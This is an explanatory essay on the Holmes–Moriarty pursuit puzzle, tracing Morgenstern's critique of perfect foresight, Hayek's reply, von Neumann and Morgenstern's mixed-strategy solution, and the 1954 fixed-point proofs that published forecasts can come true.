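# The Holmes–Moriarty problem: mutual prediction and the origins of game theory

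## Morgenstern's train puzzle and his case against perfect foresight

The Holmes–Moriarty problem is a puzzle about two people who each try to predict what the other will do. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern took it from a Sherlock Holmes story and used it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article. In the article, he argued that economists were relying on an impossible assumption, that everybody correctly foresees everything that matters, including what everybody else will do. He returned to the puzzle with the mathematician John von Neumann in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which founded game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

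### The chase

In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Final Problem* (1893), Holmes has spent three months preparing the arrest of Professor Moriarty and his gang. The police will move on Monday, and Holmes has to stay alive until then, so he and Watson leave London's Victoria Station on the Continental express, which connects with a boat across the Channel. Moriarty reaches the platform a moment too late.

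Watson assumes they have lost Moriarty. Holmes asks what he would do in Moriarty's place, and answers that he would hire a private train ("engage a special") and catch up while the passengers wait for the boat. So Holmes and Watson get off early, at Canterbury, and hide behind a pile of luggage while the special roars past. Holmes has no doubt that Moriarty would have tried to kill him.

Holmes puts himself in Moriarty's place but does not suppose that Moriarty will do the same. Conan Doyle saw this further step, and he has Holmes remark, as the special train disappears, that it would have been a masterstroke had Moriarty "deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly". Morgenstern's puzzle starts from that possibility. He also named the end of the line as Dover, while the train scene in the story mentions only "the boat".

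In game theory, a pure strategy is a definite choice, and each man has two: go on to Dover or stop at Canterbury. A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for a player. If Holmes gets 1 for escaping and −1 for being caught, and Moriarty gets the reverse, one man's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the chase is a zero-sum game. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. Moriarty's best reply is always to go to the same station as Holmes, and Holmes's is always to go to the station Moriarty doesn't choose.

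The zero-sum assumption simplifies the story slightly, though this does little harm for the train journey alone. Holmes had earlier told Moriarty that he would cheerfully accept his own destruction if it guaranteed Moriarty's, so Holmes could welcome an outcome that ruined both men.

### Round and round

Suppose that Moriarty goes to Dover, as he does in the story. Holmes foresees this and gets off at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees that, he stops his special train at Canterbury. If Holmes foresees that in turn, he stays on his train to Dover. If Moriarty foresees this too, he goes to Dover, and the cycle repeats. In this mutual prediction regress, each man's best choice depends on his forecast of the other's choice, which depends on the other's forecast of his.

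With two choices each there are only four possible pairs, so it is easy to check them all.

| Holmes gets off at | Moriarty gets off at | Result | Who changes his mind if he foresees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | Moriarty catches Holmes | Holmes, to Canterbury |
| Canterbury | Dover | Holmes escapes | Moriarty, to Canterbury |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | Moriarty catches Holmes | Holmes, to Dover |
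| Dover | Canterbury | Holmes escapes | Moriarty, to Dover |

In every row of the table, one of the two men has a reason to choose differently. The chase therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies of the kind game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other.

The puzzle can also be stated in terms of a public forecast, and this version matters for everything Morgenstern went on to say about forecasting. Suppose someone at Victoria Station announces a forecast of both men's choices, both believe it, and each makes his best reply to the other's predicted choice. A forecast that is still correct after they reply is a fixed point, and none of the four possible forecasts is one. If the forecast is that both will go to Dover, Moriarty goes there but Holmes goes to Canterbury. If it is Canterbury for Holmes and Dover for Moriarty, both go to Canterbury.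 If it is Canterbury for both, Moriarty goes there but Holmes goes to Dover. If it is Dover for Holmes and Canterbury for Moriarty, both go to Dover.

Morgenstern joked in 1928 that "from so much thinking, there would have come no action", or else the less intelligent man would have given himself up at Victoria and saved everyone the journey (quoted at the head of Robert Leonard's chapter *Wrestling with Complexity*). The second half of the joke is misleading, because thinking further ahead than the other man does not always help. If Moriarty is bound for Dover, Holmes escapes by reasoning one step beyond him and getting off at Canterbury, but if he reasons three steps beyond him, he stays on to Dover and meets him there. Holmes needs to be right about where Moriarty's thinking stops. If both men are equally good at this, neither has a step at which to stop reasoning.

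### Forecasts that people read

The puzzle first appeared on page 98 of Morgenstern's 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). He had worked on the book during a stay at Harvard, as Walter Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*. Harvard then housed a well-known forecasting service that tracked three curves, for speculation, business and money, and looked for a regular order in their movements. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such regularities, and he also made the much stronger claim that economic forecasting was impossible in principle.

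Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, finds several kinds of argument in Morgenstern's book and notes that Morgenstern contradicted himself. Morgenstern argued that economic samples are too small and varied for the methods of probability to apply, and that the processes behind the data follow only inexact laws. These objections are serious, but they look like matters of degree, and longer records or better theory might weaken them. His claim that forecasting is impossible in principle rests mostly on a further argument. An astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars, but consumers and firms act on an economist's prediction, and their reactions make it false.

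The last clause is the weak point, because a forecast can change what it describes without making itself wrong. Ulrich Fritsche and Jörg Döpke, who consider Morgenstern's book the most consistent statement of the argument, give the example of a rumour that a bank is short of cash, which leads depositors to withdraw their savings and so makes the rumour true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit Morgenstern with accurately describing how predictions act on their targets. They also report his stronger conclusion that this influence necessarily invalidates economic forecasts. Economists later disputed the word "necessarily", with proofs from 1954 that under certain conditions some published forecast will come true.

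The train chase may also not illustrate the problem of published forecasts very well. In both cases a correct forecast has to allow for the reaction to it, but nobody publishes anything in the chase. Holmes and Moriarty each forecast the other, whereas a forecasting service stands outside the group of people who read its forecasts. Holmes also has a special reason to defy Moriarty's forecast, because he stays alive by proving it wrong. Consumers who read that prices will rise next year may well change their plans, but they have no particular interest in proving the forecaster wrong.

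Arthur Marget reviewed the book at length in "Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting" (*Journal of Political Economy*, 1929), which Hendry and Morgan (1995) later reprinted. Marget placed it among the rare books that can force a field in a new direction, and he admired Morgenstern's courage in challenging the institutes that were then spending heavily on business forecasting. He was praising Morgenstern for raising the question, and said the book would deserve the closest attention even if its specific arguments turned out to be unsound. Morgenstern's own attitude to such institutes was more complicated than the book suggests, since he directed one, the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research, from 1931 to 1938.

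### The article of 1935

In "Vollkommene Voraussicht und wirtschaftliches Gleichgewicht" ("Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium"), Morgenstern turned his attention from forecasters to theorists. He called the theory of general equilibrium the pride of theoretical economics. An economic equilibrium is a state in which everyone's plans fit together, so nobody has reason to change them. Economists commonly said that such a state required perfect foresight, and Morgenstern took "perfect" literally, to mean "unlimited" foresight covering all relevant future events.

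Much of Morgenstern's article concerns how much perfect foresight would require of people. Moll (2025) translates the main passages in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*. Morgenstern argues that because everything in an economy is connected, nobody could foresee even a small part of it without foreseeing the rest. Each person would have to know how his own actions and everyone else's affect prices, and how his future behaviour will affect theirs. Only "demigods who are exactly alike among themselves" could manage it. They would also need a complete command of economic theory to work out the remote effects. This makes the theory circular, because it is meant to explain people's behaviour but has to assume that they already know the theory. Physicists don't face this problem, because atoms don't have to make assumptions about what other atoms will do.

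These passages show that perfect foresight is very unrealistic, and perhaps a strange basis for a science, but not that it is contradictory. Moll uses them against rational expectations, the modern assumption that people's forecasts agree with the predictions of the economist's own model. Perfect foresight is the special case without uncertainty. In models with many different households, people would have to forecast how the whole distribution of wealth will change in order to predict prices this way, and Moll points out that even the most sophisticated financial firms do not do this. His criticism does not depend on the train chase, which is not in the passages he translates.

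Morgenstern uses the chase to argue for a stronger claim, that unlimited foresight and equilibrium cannot coexist. He retells the story in nearly the same words as in 1928, says it contains an "insoluble paradox", and adds that the problem gets worse when more than two people are involved, as in ordinary exchange. His argument has roughly the following steps.

1. Equilibrium theorists assume that everyone has perfect foresight.
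2. Prices and quantities come from what individuals do, so perfect foresight has to cover other people's acts.
3. Other people's acts depend on what they foresee, including what they foresee about the first person. This produces an endless chain of guesses and counter-guesses.
4. No further piece of knowledge can end the chain. Only an arbitrary act can, which Morgenstern calls a "resolution": somebody simply decides.
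5. A resolution is itself an act, so people with unlimited foresight would foresee it and react to it, and the chain would start again.
6. Unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are therefore incompatible.

Step 5 answers the natural objection that Holmes could stop thinking and just pick a station. He could, but if both men have unlimited foresight, Moriarty knows which station Holmes will pick, and Holmes knows that Moriarty knows.

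Morgenstern distinguishes between the foresight of an outside observer and that of the participants. An observer who knew both men's habits of thought could predict the whole chase correctly, provided he kept the prediction to himself. Conan Doyle's Holmes thinks one step ahead and his Moriarty does not, so the observer would correctly predict that Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover. The contradiction arises only when the participants have the same foresight as the observer and act on it. Morgenstern also calls for a mathematical treatment of this kind of dependence between people's decisions, though he had none to offer in 1935.

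It is not quite clear how much of equilibrium theory Morgenstern wanted to reject. He writes that perfect foresight is "allegedly" a precondition of equilibrium, and after stating his conclusion he asks whether equilibrium theory has any proven connection with assumptions about foresight. On this reading, in step 1 he is reporting other economists' belief that equilibrium requires perfect foresight, and an economist could escape the argument by giving up that belief and keeping the equilibrium.

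### Foresight as a definition

Friedrich Hayek adopted roughly this solution in a lecture to the London Economic Club in November 1936. *Economics and knowledge* (Hayek, 1937) refers to a recent and "somewhat hotly debated" question about equilibrium and foresight, and cites Morgenstern's article in a note there. For Hayek, equilibrium means that people's plans are compatible, meaning that each person's plan rests on expecting exactly the actions that the others intend to perform. Correct foresight is therefore "the defining characteristic of a state of equilibrium" rather than a precondition for reaching it.

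His example is house-building. Brickmakers and plumbers produce materials for a certain number of houses, while future buyers save to purchase a certain number. If the numbers match, everyone can carry out his plan, and the plans are in equilibrium. The brickmaker does not have to foresee the whole economy, as Morgenstern's demigods would. His expectations have to be right only about what matters for his own decisions, and the equilibrium lasts only as long as they stay right.

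David Glasner (2020), in *Hayek, Hicks, Radner and four equilibrium concepts*, argues that Morgenstern mistook a statement about what must be true whenever an equilibrium exists for a statement about what brings an equilibrium about. In Glasner's view, the existence of an equilibrium makes correct foresight possible. Holmes and Moriarty cannot both foresee correctly because their game has no equilibrium for them to foresee.

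This account of the logic seems right, with one qualification. Glasner writes that the game has no equilibrium if the two men play it only once. That is true for pure strategies, but repetition is irrelevant. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 solution, each man uses a mixed strategy, picking his station at random with fixed probabilities, and this works for a single chase too. Glasner's earlier blog post, *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), is more careful and adds the condition that neither man can use a mixed strategy.

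Hayek's definition doesn't fully answer Morgenstern. Limiting foresight to the relevant points doesn't help Holmes, because the one thing he needs to know is where Moriarty will get off. Defining equilibrium also doesn't show that people ever reach it. Hayek admits that economists are "still pretty much in the dark" about the conditions under which people's expectations become more correct, and about how this happens. He even describes something like a slower version of Morgenstern's chain, in which people revise their decisions as they learn what others are doing, the others revise theirs, and there is no reason why this should ever end. Part of Morgenstern's worry therefore remains, as a question about how people learn.

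### From one chase to every equilibrium

An example with two drivers can test whether the chase supports a conclusion about economic equilibrium in general. The drivers approach each other on a narrow, unmarked road, and each can keep to his left or his right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash, and each gets −1.

The drivers face the same endless chain as Holmes and Moriarty. What the first driver should do depends on what he expects of the second, which depends on what the second expects of him, and so on. But if each expects the other to keep left, each one's best reply is to keep left, and learning that the other has foreseen this gives him one more reason to do it. Keeping left is therefore the best reply at every step of the chain. If both drivers are told that both will keep left, the forecast comes true, and the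 same holds for keeping right. These two outcomes are fixed points and Nash equilibria in pure strategies.

So the argument fails at step 5. In the chase, one of the two men always gains by changing his plan once he foresees the other's, whereas on the road foresight gives the drivers reason to keep to their plans. An infinite chain of mutual forecasts leads to a contradiction only when no pair of choices is a best reply on both sides. Morgenstern showed that such situations exist, but not that economic equilibrium is one of them. By Hayek's definition it cannot be, since in equilibrium nobody has a reason to change his plan. Like the drivers, the brickmaker who foresees how many houses people mean to buy wants to match their plans, and they want him to.

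It also does not follow that adding people makes things worse. Among thousands of wheat farmers, no single farmer's decision moves the price much, so nobody gains by outguessing him. He needs a reasonable forecast of the price, but he does not need to consider what the other farmers expect of him. Morgenstern's point does apply to markets that contain chases, for instance when speculators each try to sell just before the others do, but he would have had to show that every market contains one.

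Step 4 holds up rather better under the test. The drivers' payoffs give them no reason to choose one side over the other, and a mismatch can last. If each expects the wrong thing and both then switch, they are again on a collision course, like two people dodging each other in a corridor. More reasoning will not settle the matter, but a law or custom will, by choosing a side arbitrarily. That is very close to what Morgenstern meant by a resolution, except that this one still holds after everybody has foreseen it.

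## How von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the chase by random choice

In 1928 John von Neumann published a proof that two players with exactly opposed interests always have a stable way to play against each other, as long as they can leave their choices to chance. In 1935 Morgenstern argued that only an arbitrary act could end the chain of guesses between Holmes and Moriarty. The mathematics of such acts was already in the 1928 proof, but von Neumann and Morgenstern did not apply it to the chase until 1944.

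### The theorem came before the collaboration

The idea of choosing at random long predates von Neumann and Morgenstern. A Parisian named Waldegrave proposed it for the card game Le Her, in a discussion that Pierre Rémond de Montmort printed in 1713, and Fillion (2015) traces mixed-strategy equilibrium back to this period. The French mathematician Émile Borel studied such games in three notes between 1921 and 1927. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, credits Borel with seeing why mixed strategies matter. But Borel could not prove that they always produce an equilibrium, and he came to doubt that they do.

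Von Neumann presented his proof at Göttingen in December 1926, submitted it in July 1927 and published it in 1928. He added in a footnote that he had heard of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds this believable because von Neumann waited until May 1928 to have a short announcement read at the Paris academy, where Borel was a member. The announcement makes sense as a response to a rival he had just discovered, since he would have had very little reason to wait if he had known of Borel's work all along.

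In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet reopened the matter by proposing Borel as the true initiator of game theory. Von Neumann answered that Borel had not proved the decisive theorem. Fréchet thought the theorem less important than von Neumann did, since it follows easily from older results on linear inequalities. Kjeldsen argues that von Neumann did not see this connection in 1928 and reached it only gradually. It seems fair to credit Borel with the modern concept and von Neumann with the theorem.

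Von Neumann developed his theorem independently of Morgenstern's puzzle. Leonard (2009), in *New Light on von Neumann*, traces the theorem to chess and cards, and von Neumann lectured on it more than a year before Morgenstern's book on forecasting came out. According to Martin Shubik's entry on Morgenstern in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, Morgenstern learned of it later, when his 1935 article prompted the mathematician Eduard Čech to point him to von Neumann's paper.

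The two men got to know each other in Princeton. Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, describes an afternoon in February 1939 when von Neumann and the physicist Niels Bohr invited Morgenstern to tea and talked with him about games for hours. Morgenstern later explained the chase to von Neumann, who admitted he had done no work on games since 1928. In 1940 Morgenstern wrote an expanded version of the old paper, and von Neumann suggested they write the work together. They planned a pamphlet of about 100 pages, which grew into a book of more than 600.

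Leonard accepts that Morgenstern's puzzles stimulated von Neumann, but doubts that they explain so much work in the middle of a war. He also points to von Neumann's distress at Europe's political collapse, which had turned his attention to social questions. So the chase led Morgenstern to the theorem and probably helped bring von Neumann back to it, but it did not give them the method.

Chapter 3 of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* covers the theory of zero-sum games for two players and introduces mixed strategies with simple games such as Matching Pennies. The chase appears among the examples in chapter 4, where it illustrates mixed strategies but does not motivate them.

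### Choosing by lot

A mixed strategy amounts to a lottery. Moriarty could put five tickets in a hat, three marked Dover and two marked Canterbury, and go to the place named on the one he draws. The Japanese game theorist Mitsuo Suzuki explained the idea this way in 1959. Moriarty's payoff then depends on luck, so the theory uses the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

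In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Osborne (2004) shows in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that if one player shows heads half the time, the other wins half the time whatever he does. If the first player shows heads more often than that, his opponent can win more than half the time by always making the choice that beats heads. The only stable pair of strategies is for both to play 50–50.

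With payoffs of 1 and −1, the chase is the game of matching pennies, with stations instead of sides of a coin. Holmes and Moriarty should each choose a station by tossing a fair coin, which gives both an average payoff of 0.

The minimax theorem extends this to every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of pure strategies. Let A(x, y) be Moriarty's average payoff when he plays the mixed strategy x and Holmes plays y. For any x, Moriarty can work out the worst that Holmes could do to him, and he can look for the x that makes this worst case as good as possible. Holmes can likewise look for the y that makes Moriarty's best case as bad as possible. Von Neumann proved that they arrive at the same number:

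max over x of (min over y of A(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of A(x, y)) = v

This number v is the value of the game. It is easy to see that Moriarty cannot guarantee himself more than Holmes can hold him to, but it was difficult to prove that the two amounts are equal. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the probabilities the other is using, though not the ticket he will draw.

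Strategies that achieve the value are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. John Nash generalized the concept in 1950 to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum. He proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

### The book's numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern valued Holmes's two possible escapes differently. If he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on, he survives but is still in England. If he reaches Dover without Moriarty, he gets away to the Continent. They assigned Moriarty a payoff for each outcome, and Holmes gets the same number with the opposite sign.

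| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury | Moriarty's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty's best case | 100 | 100 | |

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because they describe how Moriarty feels about gambles. A gamble with a one-in-three chance of killing Holmes and a two-in-three chance of losing him to the Continent averages (1/3 × 100) + (2/3 × −50) = 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also give 0 to the outcome with Holmes stranded at Canterbury, which assumes that Moriarty finds it exactly as good as that gamble.

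With pure strategies, Moriarty can guarantee himself at most 0, by going to Dover. Holmes cannot guarantee keeping him below 100, since Moriarty might be waiting at either station. The gap between 0 and 100 measures the value of foresight in this game, because Moriarty gets at most 0 if Holmes knows where Moriarty is going, and 100 if Moriarty knows where Holmes is going.

Now let Moriarty go to Dover with probability p. His average payoff is

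- 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover,
- 0p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p if Holmes stops at Canterbury.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting 150p − 50 = 100 − 100p gives p = 0.6, and both then equal 40.

Let Holmes go to Dover with probability q. Moriarty's average payoff is

- 100q + 0(1 − q) = 100q if Moriarty goes to Dover,
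- −50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 150q if Moriarty stops at Canterbury.

Holmes wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which again happens where they are equal. This gives q = 0.4, and both again equal 40. Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, so the value of the game is 40.

Each man draws his own lot, so the chance of each outcome is the product of two probabilities.

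| Outcome | Chance | Moriarty's payoff | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Dover | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 100 | 24 |
| Both at Canterbury | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 100 | 24 |
| Holmes at Canterbury, Moriarty at Dover | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0 | 0 |
| Holmes at Dover, Moriarty at Canterbury | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | −50 | −8 |

The men meet 48% of the time. Holmes gets off safely at Canterbury 36% of the time and escapes from Dover 16% of the time.

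Holmes goes to Dover less than half the time, even though it offers the better escape, because Moriarty knows this too and goes there more often. If a clean escape counts as a loss of 300 for Moriarty instead of 50, the same equations send him to Dover 80% of the time and Holmes only 20%, and Holmes reaches the Continent in just 4% of chases. If a clean escape counts as no extra loss for Moriarty, so that only Holmes's survival matters, both men choose each station half the time and they meet in half of the chases.

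Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* notes that Holmes's 52% chance of survival is slightly better than the 50% if both men tossed fair coins. This is correct, but Holmes cannot guarantee the 52% by himself. If he goes to Dover 40% of the time and Moriarty always waits at Canterbury, Holmes dies 60% of the time. His strategy guarantees only that Moriarty's average payoff is 40, which still holds here because more of Holmes's escapes are clean. If he cares only about staying alive, he should toss a fair coin.

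### "As good as 48% dead"

In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern excuse Conan Doyle for leaving out mixed strategies, and observe that he had each man make the choice their solution gives the higher probability. (His ending is also the most likely of the four possible outcomes, at 36%.) But they call Holmes's complete victory somewhat misleading, because the odds favour Moriarty. They write that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria.

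The economist Michael Carter, in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (1988), finds this footnote extraordinary. He objects that Holmes will end up either alive or dead, so it makes no sense to call him 48% dead. He thinks von Neumann and Morgenstern confused an expectation formed before the journey with its outcome. He concludes that they had not fully absorbed their own theory, and he enjoys the irony because von Neumann had firmly dismissed Borel's claim to it.

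Read as shorthand for a probability, the remark is correct, if a little flippant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use "as good as" to show that they are speaking loosely, and they specify the moment they mean, when the train pulls out and neither man has reached his stop. At that moment Holmes has a 48% chance of dying.

Carter's wording can also be confusing, because he describes the 48% chance of death as part of the "expected payoff", which is 40. The two numbers differ because the payoff also includes the 16% of chases in which Holmes escapes to the Continent, at −50 each. They would match only if Moriarty got 100 for a killing and 0 for any escape, and then both would be 50.

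The footnote contains a similar slip. The authors explain "the odds" as the value of a play and say that they are definitely in Moriarty's favour. But Holmes is slightly more likely to survive than to die, by 52 to 48. Whether the value is positive depends on where the authors put the zero. Subtracting 50 from every payoff would change the value from 40 to −10 without giving either man a reason to play differently. A value of 40 means only that Moriarty does better on average than he would if Holmes were safe but stuck at Canterbury.

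Carter has a better case about the end of the footnote, where von Neumann and Morgenstern recall Morgenstern's 1928 joke that one could determine the loser before the start. Nobody can do that with mixed strategies, and Carter sensibly advises Holmes to insist on playing the game out. Still, the joke is weak evidence that they misunderstood a theory they had just applied correctly.

### What each man can foresee

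Suppose someone at Victoria Station announces the 1944 solution as a forecast that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, and both men believe it. Neither can raise his average payoff by changing his odds, so the forecast is a fixed point, unlike any of the four forecasts of definite choices. Thinking further about what the other expects gives neither man a reason to change his odds.

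Random choice resolves much of Morgenstern's argument, but not its most literal form. If the two men's foresight is really unlimited, they can foresee even an arbitrary act like drawing a ticket, not just the odds, and the chase starts again. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left this problem with perfect foresight unsolved, but they showed that Holmes and Moriarty can be in equilibrium without it. That is enough to refute the conclusion that such a chase has no equilibrium.

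Moriarty's destination is uncertain because he chooses it at random. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a later passage in which Morgenstern contrasts games of chance, whose probabilities are already in the game, with games of strategy, where "we introduce probability" to find the best choice.

Sakai doubts that random choice makes sense for a chase that happens only once. He cannot imagine Holmes or Moriarty drawing lots, and prefers Conan Doyle's version, in which Holmes trusts his judgement. This is hard to dispute as psychology, but it is less convincing as an objection to using averages. Payoffs of this kind already describe how a player ranks single gambles, so the average matters to Moriarty even in a single chase.

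### Why bother to draw lots?

A more awkward problem is that Moriarty has no positive reason to draw lots at all, let alone with three tickets for Dover and two for Canterbury. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty averages 40 whether he goes to Dover, stops at Canterbury, or mixes the two in any proportion. *A Predictive Theory of Games* points out that the only "advantage" of a player's particular mixture is that it makes the other players' mixtures best replies, and Moriarty has no wish to do that for Holmes.

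One reply is that the lottery protects Moriarty if Holmes works out his reasoning. Suppose Moriarty decides that both stations are equally good and picks Dover. If Holmes can follow this reasoning, he gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty gets 0. With the 60–40 lottery, Moriarty averages 40 whatever Holmes knows or wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this reason themselves when they introduced mixed strategies, saying that a player of Matching Pennies should concentrate on hiding his own intentions.

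This reason is strongest if Moriarty suspects that Holmes reasons at least as well as he does. If he is sure that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, as Holmes does in the story, he can collect 100 by going there, and the lottery would give up most of that on average. If he is sure that Holmes is playing 40–60, he needs no protection. The reason also depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, a player's equilibrium mixture still makes his opponent indifferent, but it may not protect his own payoff.

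Another reply does without the lottery. Each man picks a definite station for whatever reason he likes, and the probabilities describe the other man's beliefs about his choice. "Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4" then means that Moriarty is 40% confident of finding him there. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) that if each player in a two-player game knows the other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs, then their beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium.

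If Moriarty thinks it more than 40% likely that Holmes will go to Dover, his own best choice is Dover. Holmes knows what Moriarty believes and that he is rational, so Holmes is certain that Moriarty will go to Dover, and his own best choice is Canterbury. But Moriarty also knows what Holmes believes, so he should be certain that Holmes will stop at Canterbury, which contradicts his original belief. A belief below 40% leads to the same contradiction with the stations exchanged, so Moriarty's belief must be exactly 40%. By the same reasoning, Holmes must think it 60% likely that Moriarty will go to Dover.

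For two players, this result requires Moriarty to know exactly how confident Holmes is about what Moriarty will do, but it doesn't require an endless chain of knowledge about knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger do not explain how Moriarty could find out Holmes's confidence. Holmes also can no longer use the probabilities to choose his station. He can get off wherever he likes, provided that Moriarty remains 40% confident of finding him at Dover.

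## Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 Morgenstern held that publishing an economic forecast necessarily makes it false. This situation is simpler than the train chase, because only one person forecasts and everyone else just reacts. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, both disproved his claim in 1954. They showed that under fairly mild conditions at least one forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people have read it and reacted.

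### The proofs of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, which can change what happens. In the commodity market they studied, suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so publishing a price forecast affects the actual price. Simon studied elections, where some voters may switch to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) and others to the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Simon had learned of the problem from Hayek, as Perdomo points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

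Here is an invented election with an underdog effect. A candidate will get 55% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If a pollster publishes one, her share becomes

share = 0.55 − 0.4 × (forecast − 0.5)

The pollster privately expects the candidate to get 55%. If he announces this, she gets 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53, or 53%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. But he can look for a forecast f that will still be correct after he announces it. Setting f = 0.55 − 0.4 × (f − 0.5) gives 1.4f = 0.75, so f is about 0.536. If he announces 53.6%, she gets 53.6%.

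A square graph shows why this was bound to work. The forecast runs along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The reaction curve is a straight line that falls from 75% at the left edge to 35% at the right. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, where forecast and result are equal. The reaction curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross the diagonal.

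The line doesn't have to be straight. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner invite the reader to connect any point on the left edge to any point on the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. Any such line touches the diagonal. "Without leaving the square" means that the outcome stays within the same bounded range as the forecast. "Without lifting the pencil" means that the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, with no jumps. For a single number, the result follows from the intermediate value theorem in calculus. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to several numbers at once, such as the prices of several goods.

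Grunberg and Modigliani called these conditions sufficient but not necessary, and thought that they normally hold in the social world. Their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) quotes at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, is otherwise modest, because it assumes that the forecaster can already make correct private predictions. They admitted that their argument does not address whether this is possible. The proof therefore leaves Morgenstern's complaints about small samples and inexact laws unanswered, but it does refute his argument that readers' reactions alone make correct forecasts impossible.

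### Why the proof does not cover the train

Suppose someone publicly forecasts where Holmes will get off. Moriarty goes there, and Holmes, who expects this, gets off at the other station. If 0% stands for Canterbury and 100% for Dover, a forecast of 0% produces an outcome of 100%, and a forecast of 100% produces an outcome of 0%. These two points are opposite corners of the square, and neither is on the diagonal. No curve connects them, so there doesn't have to be a point where the diagonal is crossed.

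Letting the forecaster announce probabilities does not solve the problem by itself. With the payoffs from the 1944 book, Moriarty switches from Canterbury to Dover once the forecast chance of finding Holmes at Dover passes 40%, and Holmes again does the opposite. Holmes is therefore certain to go to Dover if the forecast is below 40% and certain not to if it is above. The reaction curve runs along the top of the square and then drops to the bottom at 40%, jumping over the diagonal, where forecasts come true. Under the 60–40 solution, a forecast of exactly 40% can come true, because both men can then be willing to choose at random.

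The economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser adapt a parallel case from the physicist David Wolpert. A central bank waits for a computer to forecast its interest rate and then sets the rate to contradict the forecast. If the computer forecasts a rise, the bank leaves the rate alone, and if it forecasts no rise, the bank raises it. Even if the computer has a perfect description of the bank's rule and can calculate what would follow each announcement, it cannot announce a correct forecast, because both possible announcements would be wrong. So no computer, however powerful, is always right in advance. It could be right about this bank if its operators kept the forecast secret until the bank had acted.

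More precise forecasts wouldn't let the computer predict the rate correctly either, though they might make its errors smaller. Suppose the bank can choose any rate from 0 to 10%. It can't contradict every forecast just by adding a quarter of a point, because it can't go above 10%. The 1954 theorem implies that a policy that contradicts every forecast must contain a jump. For example, the bank could add a quarter of a point to forecasts up to 5% and subtract a quarter of a point from higher ones. Every forecast would then be wrong by a quarter of a point, which is close enough for most purposes.

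Unlike Holmes, a central bank that wants stable prices usually gains nothing by proving a forecast wrong.

### Votes come in whole numbers

Simon's election has jumps too, because votes come in whole numbers. The physicist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had written in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility* that this criticism completely missed the point.

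Barrow is right about the theorem, but the problem matters little in practice. With 1,000 voters, the candidate's share can only change in steps of 0.1%, so the reaction curve also moves in steps and can jump across the diagonal without touching it. In the invented election, a forecast of 536 votes produces 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.036 = 0.5356, or 535.6 votes, which rounds to 536, so the forecast is still exactly right. With slightly different numbers there might be no exact answer, but the pollster could get within one vote.

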